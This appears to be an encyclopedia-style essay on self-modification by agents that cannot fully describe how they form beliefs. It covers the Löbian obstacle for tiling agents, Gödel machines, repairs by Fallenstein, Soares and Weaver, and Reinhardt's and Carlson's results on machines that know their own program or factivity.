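# Self-modification by agents that do not fully know how they form their beliefs

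## What it means to change one's own belief-forming process

In the theory of rational agents, an agent self-modifies when it directly edits the low-level processes of its own thinking as a result of deliberation. The idea comes mostly from research on artificial intelligence, where a program might rewrite its own code, but it applies to any agent that can access these processes. An agent considering such an edit has to predict what it will believe and do afterwards. How well it can predict this depends on what it knows about how it forms beliefs now.

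Suppose a surgeon offers to alter a brain circuit that affects how strongly a woman treats vivid memories as evidence. She suspects that she trusts these memories too much, and the operation would make her trust them less. Some of the effects are easy to guess, such as being less sure that she locked the front door. Others are harder to guess because vivid memories also support her views about which friends are reliable and what she is good at, and they may have helped persuade her that she needs the operation. To decide well, she has to predict what she would believe after the operation, which is hard without knowing what the circuit contributes now.

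A belief-forming process is whatever in an agent turns evidence and earlier beliefs into new beliefs. Every agent with beliefs has one. An update rule is an exact statement of which beliefs an agent will hold after any given evidence. A fully specified agent has its update rule in writing and can consult it, while an opaque agent has no accurate description of its belief-forming process.

An invented case shows what an update rule would give the woman if she had one. Suppose that her brain follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, the rule is:

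odds after the memory = odds before the memory × L

Here she treats a vivid memory as L times more likely if the event happened than if it did not. If L is 9 and she starts at even odds that she locked the door, a vivid memory of locking it brings her to 9 to 1, or 90%. An operation that cuts L to 3 would leave her at 75%. For an event she initially thought unlikely, at odds of 1 to 4, the same operation would move her from 69% to 43%, from thinking it probably happened to thinking it probably did not. If she knew the formula and both values of L, she could work out every such shift before the operation. But she does not know her L, whether her brain uses anything like a single L, or whether the same circuit also governs how vividly she imagines things that never happened.

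### What counts as self-modification

Almost any agent changes itself in some sense, so the term "self-modification" needs narrowing. Much of the argument about where to draw the line took place in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), a post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in the post a draft paper, based on his work with Marcello Herreshoff, about agents that approve the construction of successors very similar to themselves. He said in the comments that he meant "directly editing one's own low-level algorithms" by high-level deliberation, and that changing one's diet in order to think differently did not count. He suggested that anyone who disliked this use of the word could replace it with the made-up word "fzoom".

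Several commenters thought it hard to separate self-modification from ordinary learning. One pointed out that any agent that takes in information modifies itself all the time. Another replied with the example of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a fixed table of rules and a tape whose contents change as it works. Learning a fact is like changing the tape, and self-modification is like changing the table. But a universal Turing machine reads another machine's rules from its tape and carries them out, so changing the simulated machine's table only changes the universal machine's tape. The distinction fits brains even less well, because a brain stores what it learns by altering the same connections it thinks with. Yudkowsky's definition therefore has to depend on how the change happens: the agent deliberates about its own low-level process and then alters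 that process directly.

Other participants thought the emphasis on editing was a mistake. One was more interested in an agent that can foresee how its beliefs will change as evidence comes in, and can conclude either that its decisions will improve or that its way of changing its mind needs a slight correction. A commenter under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* asked why the draft framed its problem as self-modification rather than as planning and self-prediction. This objection has considerable merit, because an agent that cannot predict what its later self will conclude has trouble with any plan that leaves choices to that later self, whether or not it edits anything in between. Editing makes the trouble worse, because the agent's experience of its own past thinking may no longer help it predict its future thinking.

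### Unknown outputs and unknown rules

Two gaps in self-knowledge can spoil a prediction of this sort, and discussions often run them together.

An agent faces an unknown output when it has its rule written down but has not computed what the rule will yield. For example, a program might accept a mathematical statement exactly when it finds a proof of it from a fixed list of axioms. Even with a complete description of this rule, the program would have to run the search to determine whether it will ever accept some unsettled conjecture. One participant in the LessWrong thread wanted an AI to be able to reason about this kind of situation. Given an exact mathematical expression for the beliefs that a copy of itself would hold after running for longer or with more memory, the AI would judge that those beliefs were probably closer to the truth than its present ones, even without knowing what they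 were. That judgment would give it a reason to build a more powerful version of itself, or simply to go on thinking.

An agent faces an unknown rule when it has no explicit statement of the rule. For example, a juror may believe a witness without being able to say how much the witness's steady voice influenced her, or how many contradictions would have outweighed it. Thinking longer will not tell her, because she has no formula to apply. She would have to study herself much as a psychologist would, by recording which witnesses she believes and looking for a pattern.

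The program with an unknown output can often establish general facts about itself without computing any particular result. For example, it can establish from its own text that it will never accept a statement without a proof. If someone changes one line, the program can analyse the new text in the same way, because it is as exact as the old. The juror, however, can only generalise about herself from cases, and the next case may prove her wrong. If one part of her process changes, she has a different process that she also cannot describe.

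Systems that engineers train rather than design fall between the program and the juror. The makers of a neural network have a file of every number in it, and anyone can get the output for a given input by running the file. In that respect, only the output is unknown. But the file does not label which numbers encode a belief or what the network treats as evidence for it, and the network does not ordinarily inspect the file when it answers a question. A trained network of this kind is therefore an opaque agent, even though its makers could copy it perfectly, because an exact record of its arithmetic does not state which beliefs follow from which evidence.

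Much of the formal work on self-modification deals only with unknown outputs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extend their formalism to deterministic environments that are partly unknown to the agents, and offer what they call a very crude extension to probabilistic ones. Their agents lack some knowledge of the world around them, but the set-up fully specifies the rules by which they decide.

### The exchange between Beckstead and Yudkowsky

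The draft's main difficulty is the Löbian obstacle, named after a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. An agent that acts on proofs cannot approve a successor that relies on the same proof system, because it cannot formally prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes this failure as an inability to form trust.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead doubted that anything like this would be a problem for real machines, because it is not a problem for people. He argued that genes and culture have changed human thinking very many times, and that many of the changes succeeded. Genes and culture also produced individuals who can alter their own thinking without getting stuck. They probably did this by fairly simple search, without sophisticated mathematics, so the developers of advanced AI might get past the obstacle in their ordinary work.

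Yudkowsky agreed that people looking at their own source code would not find a Löbian obstacle. He wrote that they would say "What?". "Humans have no idea under what exact circumstances they will believe something", and that creates its own problems. The obstacle appears in formal work because researchers start with systems they can handle, which are weak but can define exactly what they will believe. He considered human mathematicians stronger than the usual axioms of set theory, even with powerful axioms of infinity added. Yet nobody knows how they work, what might go wrong in them, or what would change if someone edited one of their billions of neural circuits. He allowed that tolerating very small errors in probability might remove the obstacle. A contributor to *Seeking Collaborators*, a later post on the same line of research, had lost interest in the logical approach because probabilistic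 results looked strong enough.

Beckstead took people's untroubled record as a sign that minds can overcome the obstacle. If Yudkowsky's reply is right, people have never faced it, because someone who cannot write down the system she reasons with cannot try to prove that system sound. His point does not depend on the claim about the strength of mathematicians, which is much more open to dispute than the claim that they cannot describe their own reasoning exactly.

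Beckstead found the answer helpful and replied with two examples. In the first, a person and a computer predict the weather together, and we treat them as a single reasoner. The person makes basic changes to the computer, expecting the pair to forecast better, and meets no logical obstacle. In the second, a person takes up a new mental habit, which may be modest, such as avoiding a certain action while in a certain mood, or more basic, such as updating explicitly by Bayes' rule in certain circumstances. People convince themselves that such habits are improvements, again without meeting a logical obstacle. One possible reply is that neither example involves directly editing low-level algorithms. Beckstead asked why, in that case, the logical trouble should arise only with such editing.

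His partial answer was that the obstacle seemed to matter only when an agent tries to show that one set of fundamental standards for belief is better than another. Faster computers, better search algorithms and improved mid-level statistical methods do not raise it. He also guessed that an agent with minimally decent fundamental standards could never prove that changing them would be an improvement.

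Another commenter compared reprogramming the weather computer to education, and an AI rewriting its own source code to a person injecting a drug he has just invented. The drug may alter how he makes decisions, and he may not be able to tell how until he has taken it. It may also remove his wish to go back. For example, a drug could relieve depression by making him incapable of desire, and he would then have no desire to restore himself. People mostly manage drugs by trial and error and by noticing what has happened to others who took them, which helps little with a new drug.

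The comparison suggests a better answer to Beckstead than the word "low-level" does. The forecaster checks the altered computer against the actual weather, using judgment that the alteration did not touch. Someone with a new habit about anger can check after a month whether she has made fewer mistakes, and drop the habit if she has not. The habit of applying Bayes' rule is closer to the difficult cases, since it affects how she weighs evidence, but she can still compare the results with her old intuitions. After the operation on her memory circuit, however, the woman would assess her new way of weighing memories partly by using memories weighed in that way. Beckstead's examples show that an agent can improve its thinking a great deal without changing the part of itself that judges the improvement, but they are less reassuring about changes to that part.

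Beckstead's argument from evolution drew other replies. One compared it to doubting the value of formal logic because evolution had made people good at reasoning without any formal system. Beckstead rejected the comparison. He was predicting that AI developers would get past the obstacle somehow, not that they would do it the way humans had, so his argument did not imply that formal methods were useless. Another participant agreed that evolution had to give people some ability to predict themselves, but thought it did not need to make that ability extremely reliable. How much reliability a long series of changes requires is a separate dispute.

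### What a prediction about a self-change needs

An agent can predict the result of changing its own thinking only if it has a description of its current process, a reason to trust that process, and a model of how the change would affect it.

The agent needs a description of its current belief-forming process so that it knows what it is starting from. It also needs to trust that process, because it uses the same process to predict what the change will do. If vivid memories mislead the woman, they may have misled her about how the surgeon's earlier patients fared. The agent's model of the edit has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes, because a circuit that weights memories may have other functions too.

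A fully specified agent starts with a description of how it forms beliefs. It can also, at least in principle, model an edit by comparing its program before and after. Yudkowsky expected the early stages of self-modification to take place inside a computer chip, which is a highly deterministic environment. If the agent accepts nothing short of proof, however, the Löbian obstacle makes it difficult for the agent to trust the modified program.

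An opaque agent faces different difficulties. It has no accurate description of how it forms beliefs, so it also lacks an accurate model of the edit, since nobody can predict what weakening a circuit will do without some idea of what the circuit does. It can still have an ordinary degree of trust in its process. The woman can know that her beliefs have mostly served her well without knowing how she formed them, but that record is evidence about her current process and does not automatically extend to the one she would have after the operation.

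She can fill part of the gap with other patients' histories. If the surgeon has treated two hundred people, those histories give her a rough statistical model of the edit's effects, even if no one understands the circuit. She might learn that most patients became less certain about their childhoods and that few wanted the operation reversed. How well this applies to her depends on how similar her brain is to theirs, which she cannot check by introspection. The low number of regrets is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the patients judged the result with the altered circuit.

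## Agents that know their exact rules and the limit on trusting successors

Unlike the woman considering the operation, a fully specified agent has a description of its own thinking. Researchers have designed several such agents on paper and worked out what the agents could prove about changes to themselves. These agents can prove a good deal, but the Löbian obstacle limits what they can prove about a successor with the same rules.

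### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be poor, and a proof searcher that works from axioms. Some axioms specify how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory, for example that the counter marking the current instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps. Others describe the initial program, including the proof searcher itself, and whatever the designers know about the environment. The axioms also define a utility function, typically the expected sum of future rewards, which accounts for the resources that computation uses, including the proof search.

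The searcher tries small programs that write proofs and candidate rewrites. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, none of which can insert an incorrect theorem. The machine carries out a rewrite once it has proved that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Schmidhuber calls this statement a target theorem.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it continues the search and may find a better rewrite later. Suppose that one rewrite would double the machine's speed but prevent a later rewrite that would make it ten times as fast. If the unmodified machine would find the later rewrite soon enough, the target theorem for the earlier one is false, and a machine with true axioms will not prove it. Schmidhuber therefore calls the machine's self-changes globally optimal. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates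 this result as covering every self-change that the machine executes through a certified proof. The result does not guarantee that the machine will ever find such a proof.

Schmidhuber accepted that even a machine with unlimited computing power must ignore improvements it cannot prove, and that in some contrived environments it could never prove any target theorem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that any agent that demands a sound proof misses infinitely many true improvements. A program can list all the provable improvements by checking every possible proof, but no program can list exactly the true ones. If the proofs missed only finitely many, someone could add those to the program, and it would then list exactly the true improvements, which is impossible.

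More recent systems named after the Gödel machine do not require a proof that each change is an improvement. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes one of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which searches over modified versions of a coding agent and judges them by benchmark results. It rewrites the code around its language models but does not change the models themselves, which are the opaque part. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the proof with a statistical test and limit the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement.

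### Approving a successor

In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff make it as easy as possible for an agent to approve a successor like itself. According to *the loebian obstacle and why you should care*, the agent's environment is fully known, deterministic and closed, and each outcome either satisfies the agent's goal or does not. The agent uses a formal system T, a set of axioms and rules of inference. It takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the goal or changes nothing that matters.

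Suppose a program of this kind controls the valves of a water tank, and its goal is to never let the tank overflow. An engineer offers to replace it with a program that has the same axioms and the same rule for acting but searches for proofs twice as fast. The controller has to prove in T that installing the replacement is safe, although most people would accept it immediately.

It cannot do this by checking the successor's future actions one at a time, because the successor is supposed to find proofs that the controller has not found. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff make this a requirement, which they call the Vingean principle: a parent should not have to know exactly what its child will do, since a child whose every action the parent can predict is hardly any smarter than the parent. The controller therefore has to reason about all of the successor's possible actions together. The natural argument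 is:

1. The successor takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves about the safety of the successor's actions is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes is safe.

The controller can establish the first line by reading the successor's code, and the conclusion follows from the two lines above it. The second line is the problem, because the controller has to prove it in T, while the engineer accepts it because she believes T's axioms.

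Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), found the same gap in an agent that deals with uncertainty. Their agent has a default action for each observation and a clever but not fully trusted component, the suggester, which proposes alternatives. The agent takes an alternative only if the suggester also supplies a valid proof in T that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The designers can easily argue that this agent does at least as well as its default, because it takes either the default or an action that T proves to be at least as good. Their argument assumes that T's theorems are true. To use the same argument about a successor built in the same way, the agent would also have to prove that T's theorems are true.

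### Löb's theorem

It helps to write □φ for "T proves φ". A system that includes basic arithmetic can express this as a claim about numbers, because one can assign a number to every formula and every proof. What the controller needs, for every sentence φ about the safety of an action, is:

□φ → φ

Löb's theorem is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. The theorem applies to any system with enough arithmetic and a checkable list of axioms.

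The proof uses four facts. Whenever T proves a sentence, it can also prove that the sentence is provable, because checking a finished proof is simple arithmetic. T can prove that if an implication and its first half are both provable, then so is its second half. T can also prove that whatever is provable is provably provable (□φ → □□φ). Finally, Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ".

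Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then T also proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → φ), because line 1 is provable, so a proof of L gives a proof of what L implies.
3. □L → (□□L → □φ), by applying the fact about implications to line 2.
4. □L → □□L, because whatever is provable is provably provable.
5. □L → □φ, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → φ, from line 5 and the assumption that □φ → φ.
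7. L, because L is equivalent to line 6.
8. □L, because T has just proved L.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

The argument works whatever φ is about. Let φ be "opening the inlet when the tank is full is safe". This is false, so if T's theorems are all true, T does not prove φ. By Löb's theorem, T also does not prove "if T proves φ, then φ". The controller therefore cannot use a proof in T to rule out that its successor will prove φ and act on it. If φ is instead "0 = 1", the conditional is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. The result is then Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

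If T proved the premise for every action, it would prove that every action was safe, including the disastrous ones. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, T would prove that every possible action was at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst possible policy. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes more generally that a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it already has the answer. It adds that methods that estimate quantities from arguments short of proof may escape this limit.

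If the successor shows the controller a proof that closing a certain valve is safe, the controller can still check each step and accept the conclusion. It can also trust a successor whose proofs it can work through in advance. Löb's theorem prevents it from trusting proofs it has not seen, which are the proofs that would make a faster successor useful.

Fallenstein and Soares argue informally that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. To justify becoming another Gödel machine with the same proof system, a Gödel machine needs the premise it cannot prove. The target theorem adds another difficulty, because it compares the rewrite with leaving the code alone. The machine cannot prove its own proof system consistent, so it cannot rule out a contradiction, from which one can prove anything. If there were one, the unmodified machine might happen to "prove" that the best possible policy was an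 improvement, and adopt it. By this argument, the machine cannot prove that any particular rewrite is strictly better than staying as it is. This is compatible with Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, which applies only to rewrites that the machine has proved useful. A particular machine might still find some other proof that a rewrite is useful, but that proof could not rely on the obvious reason for becoming faster, which is that the machine would find more proofs and act on them.

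### Why the agent cannot simply assume the premise

Adding the premise to T as an axiom does not solve the problem. Logicians can construct a system with an axiom asserting that its own theorems are true, but by Löb's theorem such a system proves every statement, so its proofs are no evidence that a statement is true.

Fallenstein and Soares also give an informal example of how this kind of trust can go wrong, which they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice a moment later with the same code. It reasons that waiting is fine, because its later self will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. Each later self reasons the same way, so no one ever presses the button.

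An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, avoids the paradox because it cannot prove that its later self's conclusions will be true. It therefore cannot approve waiting, so it presses the button. For this reason, Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. The obstacle prevents some good changes, but removing it carelessly could allow some very bad ones. An early attempt to avoid the obstacle by using probabilities was vulnerable to almost the same paradox.

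### Successors with weaker systems

An agent can get the premise from a stronger system than the one it wants to trust. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another.

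Starting with T₁₀₀₀ only postpones this. Starting with infinitely many layers of trust does not help either. Logicians index such systems by ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite, and any decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. A first agent with infinitely many layers can choose how many rewrites to allow for, but it has to set a limit.

The successors also become worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, and new heads grow back according to a fixed rule. The player always wins eventually. The usual axioms of arithmetic prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. An agent that also trusts whatever those axioms prove can draw the general conclusion. If it builds a successor without that extra trust, the successor can't.

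### Repairs and what they cost

The 2013 paper contains two technical repairs. One reverses the sequence, so that each system trusts the next one up and there is always another system to trust. In the simplest version, T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on. This fails because T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any of its own proofs into a proof in T₁. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it also trusts itself, and Löb's theorem makes it inconsistent.

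Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore make the trust conditional. Tₙ trusts the next system only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in some stronger theory, such as set theory. T₀ can verify this condition for any particular n by inspecting n. It cannot prove the condition for all n, because that would amount to proving the stronger theory consistent, so it can no longer raise all the indices safely. As a side effect, T₀ concludes that the condition fails for some n, because it can prove that T₀ would be inconsistent if the condition held for every n. If the agent's base system is arithmetic and the stronger theory is set theory, the agent will believe that set theory contains a contradiction.

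The paper's other repair, called parametric polymorphism, lets the parent and the child use the same system. It adds a symbol k, which the system knows only to be a natural number. A new axiom lets the agent accept what the system proves if k is greater than zero and the agent replaces k with k − 1 in the conclusion. When a child proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for k − 1 steps. A mathematician working outside the system can show that it is consistent for every value of k, so the guarantee can cover any finite number of steps. It is much less clear what k would mean to the agent, or what it would mean to believe such a system.

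Fallenstein and Soares prefer a result from Fallenstein's earlier work. There is an infinite sequence of systems, all of which prove only truths, in which each system can prove that the next system's theorems of a certain form are true. These theorems state that, for every time t, a condition holds up to t, where a computer can check the claim for each t. "The tank never overflows" has this form if the environment is computable. Since the sequence has no last system, the agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely.

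The drawback is that many claims do not have this form. The procrastinating agent's belief that someone will eventually press the button does not, because no finite period of waiting can refute it. Comparisons of expected utility also seem to lack it, since they concern an infinite future. Fallenstein and Soares solve this for agents that discount later rewards. They take the new action's expected rewards up to one time, assume the highest possible rewards after that, and check whether the total is at least what the default earns up to a second time. If this holds for every choice of the two times, the new action is at least as good overall, because the discounted value of the assumed rewards shrinks to zero as the first time moves later. Each comparison is a finite calculation when the utilities, the discounts and the sum of all the discounts are computable fractions. An agent that does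 not discount the future gets no such guarantee, and Fallenstein and Soares leave a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

The mathematician Nik Weaver tries a different repair in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He extends arithmetic with a predicate for what one may assert, as distinct from what one can formally prove. This works when one agent has to accept another's judgment that a particular action is permissible. Self-modification is harder because the agent has to affirm in advance every such judgment its successor might make, and it cannot affirm even that its own current reasoning is sound. Weaver suggests letting the successor think but not act, so that his method applies again. For a machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its source code it may rewrite.

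### Trust that is not a theorem

Morgan Rogers argued in *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a LessWrong post, that no repair is necessary. A formal system consists of symbols and rules for manipulating them, and an agent needs an interpretation that connects the symbols to the world before it can use its proofs to control a tank. Any agent that acts on its proofs must assume that this interpretation is sound, meaning that what it proves will be true of the tank. By Löb's theorem, the system cannot prove this assumption, but Rogers saw no reason why it should. A chess program plays by its rules without containing the assumption that they are the correct rules of chess. In the same way, an agent that relies on its own proofs in T can rely on proofs in T from anyone else, so it can leave the proving to a faster subordinate.

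A commenter replied that adding the belief that T is sound to T gives the agent a larger system, T′. An agent that reasons in T′ can trust one that reasons only in T, but not one that also believes T is sound. Since the first agent holds that belief itself, it still cannot endorse all of its own reasoning.

Rogers answered that the subordinate's other beliefs do not matter as long as it acts only on proofs in T. The commenter then asked what the first agent acts on. If the first agent may act on proofs in T′, its subordinate has a weaker basis for action than it does, and the descending pattern returns. If the first agent too may act only on proofs in T, it cannot prove in T that handing over to the subordinate is safe, and its belief in T's soundness does not affect what it does.

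Rogers accepted Löb's theorem and disputed only its relevance, arguing that a definition of trust must be flawed if it prevents an agent from trusting itself. The commenter understood trust as willingness to rely on another agent for critical tasks. I think the commenter has the stronger argument. Rogers is right that an agent can accept a finished proof from a subordinate, but the original problem was whether the controller may hand over the valves before it has seen the proofs. To solve that problem, Rogers would have to explain how a belief outside T can permit an action, and the post gives no rule for this.

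The commenter allowed that an agent might instead avoid the problem by using logic as a tool, while some other part of the agent, which is not a formal system, decides when to rely on it. This seems closer to how people use mathematics. The agent's judgment of a successor would then depend on that other part, which may be opaque even if the agent's logic is not.

### What an agent must know about itself to state the premise

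The controller runs into the obstacle only because it can write down the sentence □φ. This sentence, "T proves φ", means that there is a finite list of formulas ending in φ, in which each formula is either an axiom of T or follows from earlier ones by T's rules. Writing it out in full requires specifying the axioms and rules, which the controller can do because they are part of its program.

The juror who cannot say how much a witness's steady voice influenced her has no axioms to write down. She can say "whatever I conclude is true", but this refers to her reasoning without describing it, and the proof of Löb's theorem does not apply to her reasoning. Line 8 of the proof, for example, requires that T can check its own proofs, and she has no comparable way to check that a conclusion came from the process she is asking about.

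*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) models agents somewhat like her. Their beliefs are consistent and backed by strong evidence, and what they know is true, but they do not always know whether they know something. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in the resulting logic, for belief or for knowledge. For belief, the logic lacks the principle behind line 4, that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. This supports the view that the obstacle depends on a kind of self-knowledge that people do not have, but it does not show that such an agent can tell which of a successor's conclusions to accept.

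Löb's theorem may not apply to a trained neural network's answers. Its makers could use its weights to write an exact arithmetical sentence meaning "this network answers yes when someone asks whether φ", so they could state a version of the premise, that whenever the network answers yes, φ is true. But the proof of the theorem also requires the network's answers to obey the laws of provability. For example, if the network accepts an implication and its first half, it must accept the second half too. Training does not guarantee this. Whether or not the theorem applies, the premise is false for a network that sometimes answers yes when φ is false.

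An opaque agent can therefore avoid the Löbian obstacle without having any better reason to trust its successor. The controller at least knows which assumption it lacks, and an engineer who believes T's axioms can supply it from outside and approve the replacement. The woman and her surgeon cannot identify the corresponding assumption about her memory circuit.

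## Knowing one's own rules versus knowing that one's beliefs are true

The valve controller has a complete description of its program, and the woman has a general trust in her beliefs. Logicians have asked whether one agent could have both and be certain of both. An idealised machine that never believes anything false can know exactly which program it runs or that everything it knows is true, but not both. This result came from a dispute about whether people are machines.

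### Lucas's argument and Benacerraf's answer

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that minds are not machines. For any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, Gödel constructed a true sentence that the system cannot prove. A machine that proves theorems corresponds to such a system, so there is a true sentence it will never prove. Lucas claimed that a person can see that the sentence is true, and can therefore do something the machine cannot.

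Paul Benacerraf replied to Lucas in 1967 in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (republished 2003). Someone who follows Gödel's reasoning learns only that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine, which Benacerraf calls Maud, can prove that conditional too, so to do better than Maud, Lucas has to know that she is consistent.

Benacerraf then tried to build the best argument he could on Lucas's behalf. Suppose that Lucas can prove only true things, and that some machine W meets three conditions:

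- Lucas can prove that W's theorems include basic arithmetic.
- Lucas can prove that all of W's theorems follow from things he can prove.
- W proves everything that follows from things Lucas can prove.

Since Lucas proves only truths, the consequences of what he can prove are consistent. He can prove this with the argument he has just given. He can also prove that all of W's theorems are among these consequences, so he can prove that W is consistent. W proves everything that follows from what he can prove, so W also proves its own consistency. But by Gödel's second theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. The consequences of what Lucas can prove would then be inconsistent too, which contradicts the starting point.

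Lucas would conclude that no machine can prove everything he can. Benacerraf pointed out that the contradiction also disappears if Lucas cannot prove the required facts about W. W might match him perfectly but have a program so complicated that he could never identify it as his own. Lucas needs W's actual program, because nobody can write down its Gödel sentence from a description like "the machine in that box". Watching a closed box's output may never reveal its program, and Benacerraf thought the same could be true of oneself: "if I am a Turing machine, then perhaps I cannot ascertain which one".

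Even if Lucas had a readable listing of his own program and studied every line, he could not prove both that the program was adequate for arithmetic and that he could prove everything it proved.

Lucas answered Benacerraf in *Satan stultified* (1968, republished 2003). He described his argument as a dialogue in which a mechanist claims that Lucas is a particular machine and Lucas refutes that claim. He thought the claim that he is some unspecified machine was not worth disputing. He also accused Benacerraf of omega-inconsistency, which here means claiming that some program describes Lucas even though, for each particular program, there is an argument that it does not. In his view, the mechanist supplies the premise that the machine is consistent, since an inconsistent machine could not be equivalent to a rational person. Lucas added that believing in one's own consistency is partly a decision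 to discipline one's thinking and fix contradictions as they turn up.

The reply works against a mechanist who names a program and vouches for its consistency, but it is weaker against Benacerraf. To refute each program in turn, Lucas has to check whether he could prove everything the program proves. A program can prove infinitely many statements, and he gives no general method for checking them.

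### What it means for a machine to know something

In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt made the question precise by writing axioms for a machine that knows things. Samuel Alexander (2011) gives a short version in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*. In it, a machine lists everything it knows in the language of arithmetic, extended by a symbol K. K(φ) means "I know φ" and is true exactly when φ is on the list. The list might include "1 + 1 = 2" and K(1 + 1 = 2). Alexander identifies the machine with its list and requires only that some program could print the list item by item.

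A knowing machine has five properties:

1. It knows every tautology, such as "φ or not φ".
2. If it knows "φ implies ψ" and also knows φ, then it knows ψ.
3. It knows the usual axioms of arithmetic.
4. It knows that it has the three properties above.
5. Everything it knows is true. In symbols, K(φ) → φ.

The last property is factivity, which means that the machine lists only true sentences. A machine that lists every sentence is not factive, because its list includes "0 ≠ 0". A machine can be factive without knowing that it is. For example, a machine that lists exactly what follows from the usual axioms of arithmetic is factive, but it does not know K(φ) → φ for every φ.

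Alexander considers two more properties. A machine has knowledge of factivity if, for every φ, it knows K(φ) → φ. It has knowledge of its program if, for some particular number e and every φ, it knows that K(φ) is true exactly when program number e outputs φ. Here e identifies the program's text in a fixed numbering of all possible programs.

### Why no machine can know both

Suppose that a knowing machine has knowledge of factivity and knows that it runs program e. The method of self-reference that produced the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem also produces a sentence G that arithmetic proves equivalent to "program e never outputs G". The contradiction takes seven lines:

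1. G ↔ program e never outputs G, by the construction of G.
2. K(G) ↔ program e outputs G, because the machine knows this and everything it knows is true.
3. K(G) ↔ not G, from lines 1 and 2.
4. K(G) → G, by factivity.
5. G, because if G were false, line 3 would give K(G), and line 4 would then make G true.
6. K(G), because the machine knows lines 1, 2 and 4, and G follows from them by logic.
7. Not G, from lines 3 and 6, which contradicts line 5.

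Whether the machine knows that it is factive matters only at line 6. If it is factive but does not know it, an engineer who trusts the machine can still follow the first five lines and conclude that G is true and that the machine will never output it. The machine cannot draw these conclusions itself because it does not know line 4.

If the machine knows that it is factive but does not know its program, it lacks line 2 instead. It can construct a sentence like G for every program, including e, but it cannot tell which of these sentences is about its own output.

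Reinhardt concluded that a knowing machine cannot know its own program. Alexander noticed that this conclusion relies on the machine also knowing its own factivity, that is, knowing that whatever it knows is true. Reinhardt had not listed this as a separate assumption, but had included factivity among the properties that the machine knows itself to have. If the machine is not required to know its own factivity, it can know its own program.

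### A machine that knows it is truthful

The theorem rules out a machine having both kinds of knowledge, but it doesn't show that a machine can have either one. To show that a machine can know its own factivity, Alexander takes the five properties and the axioms of arithmetic as axioms and lets the machine list everything that follows from them. The list then contains K(φ) → φ for every φ. But it might also contain something false, which would make some of those statements false as well.

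To rule this out, he temporarily gives K a stricter meaning, so that K(φ) holds only if φ follows from the axioms and is also true. Factivity then holds by definition, and he checks that the other axioms are true as well. Everything that follows from the axioms is therefore true on the stricter meaning. This means the truth requirement excludes nothing, so the two meanings agree and the machine's list contains no falsehoods.

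This machine does not know that it is a machine. Reinhardt conjectured that it could know this too, provided that it did not know which machine it was, and Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, compares the two claims. Let φ(x) be any statement about a number x, such as "program x runs forever". A machine that knows its own program would satisfy the following for every such φ:

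There is an e such that I know that program e lists exactly the numbers x for which I know φ(x).

Reinhardt found a φ for which this contradicts the axioms. Carlson's machine satisfies a version with "I know" at the front:

I know that there is an e such that program e lists exactly the numbers x for which I know φ(x).

In the same way, someone who buys a raffle ticket may know that some ticket will win without knowing which one.

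Carlson's proof is much harder than the one for factivity alone. As Alexander explains in *Fast-collapsing theories* (2013), Carlson divides the machine's knowledge into stages and replaces K with a separate operator for each stage. The stages continue past all the finite numbers, so he indexes them with ordinals. Knowledge about what the machine knows at one stage belongs to a later stage, which removes the circularity. He then shows that, at regular intervals, moving to a later stage adds no knowledge about statements that mention only the earlier ones. He can therefore erase the stage labels and recover a single K.

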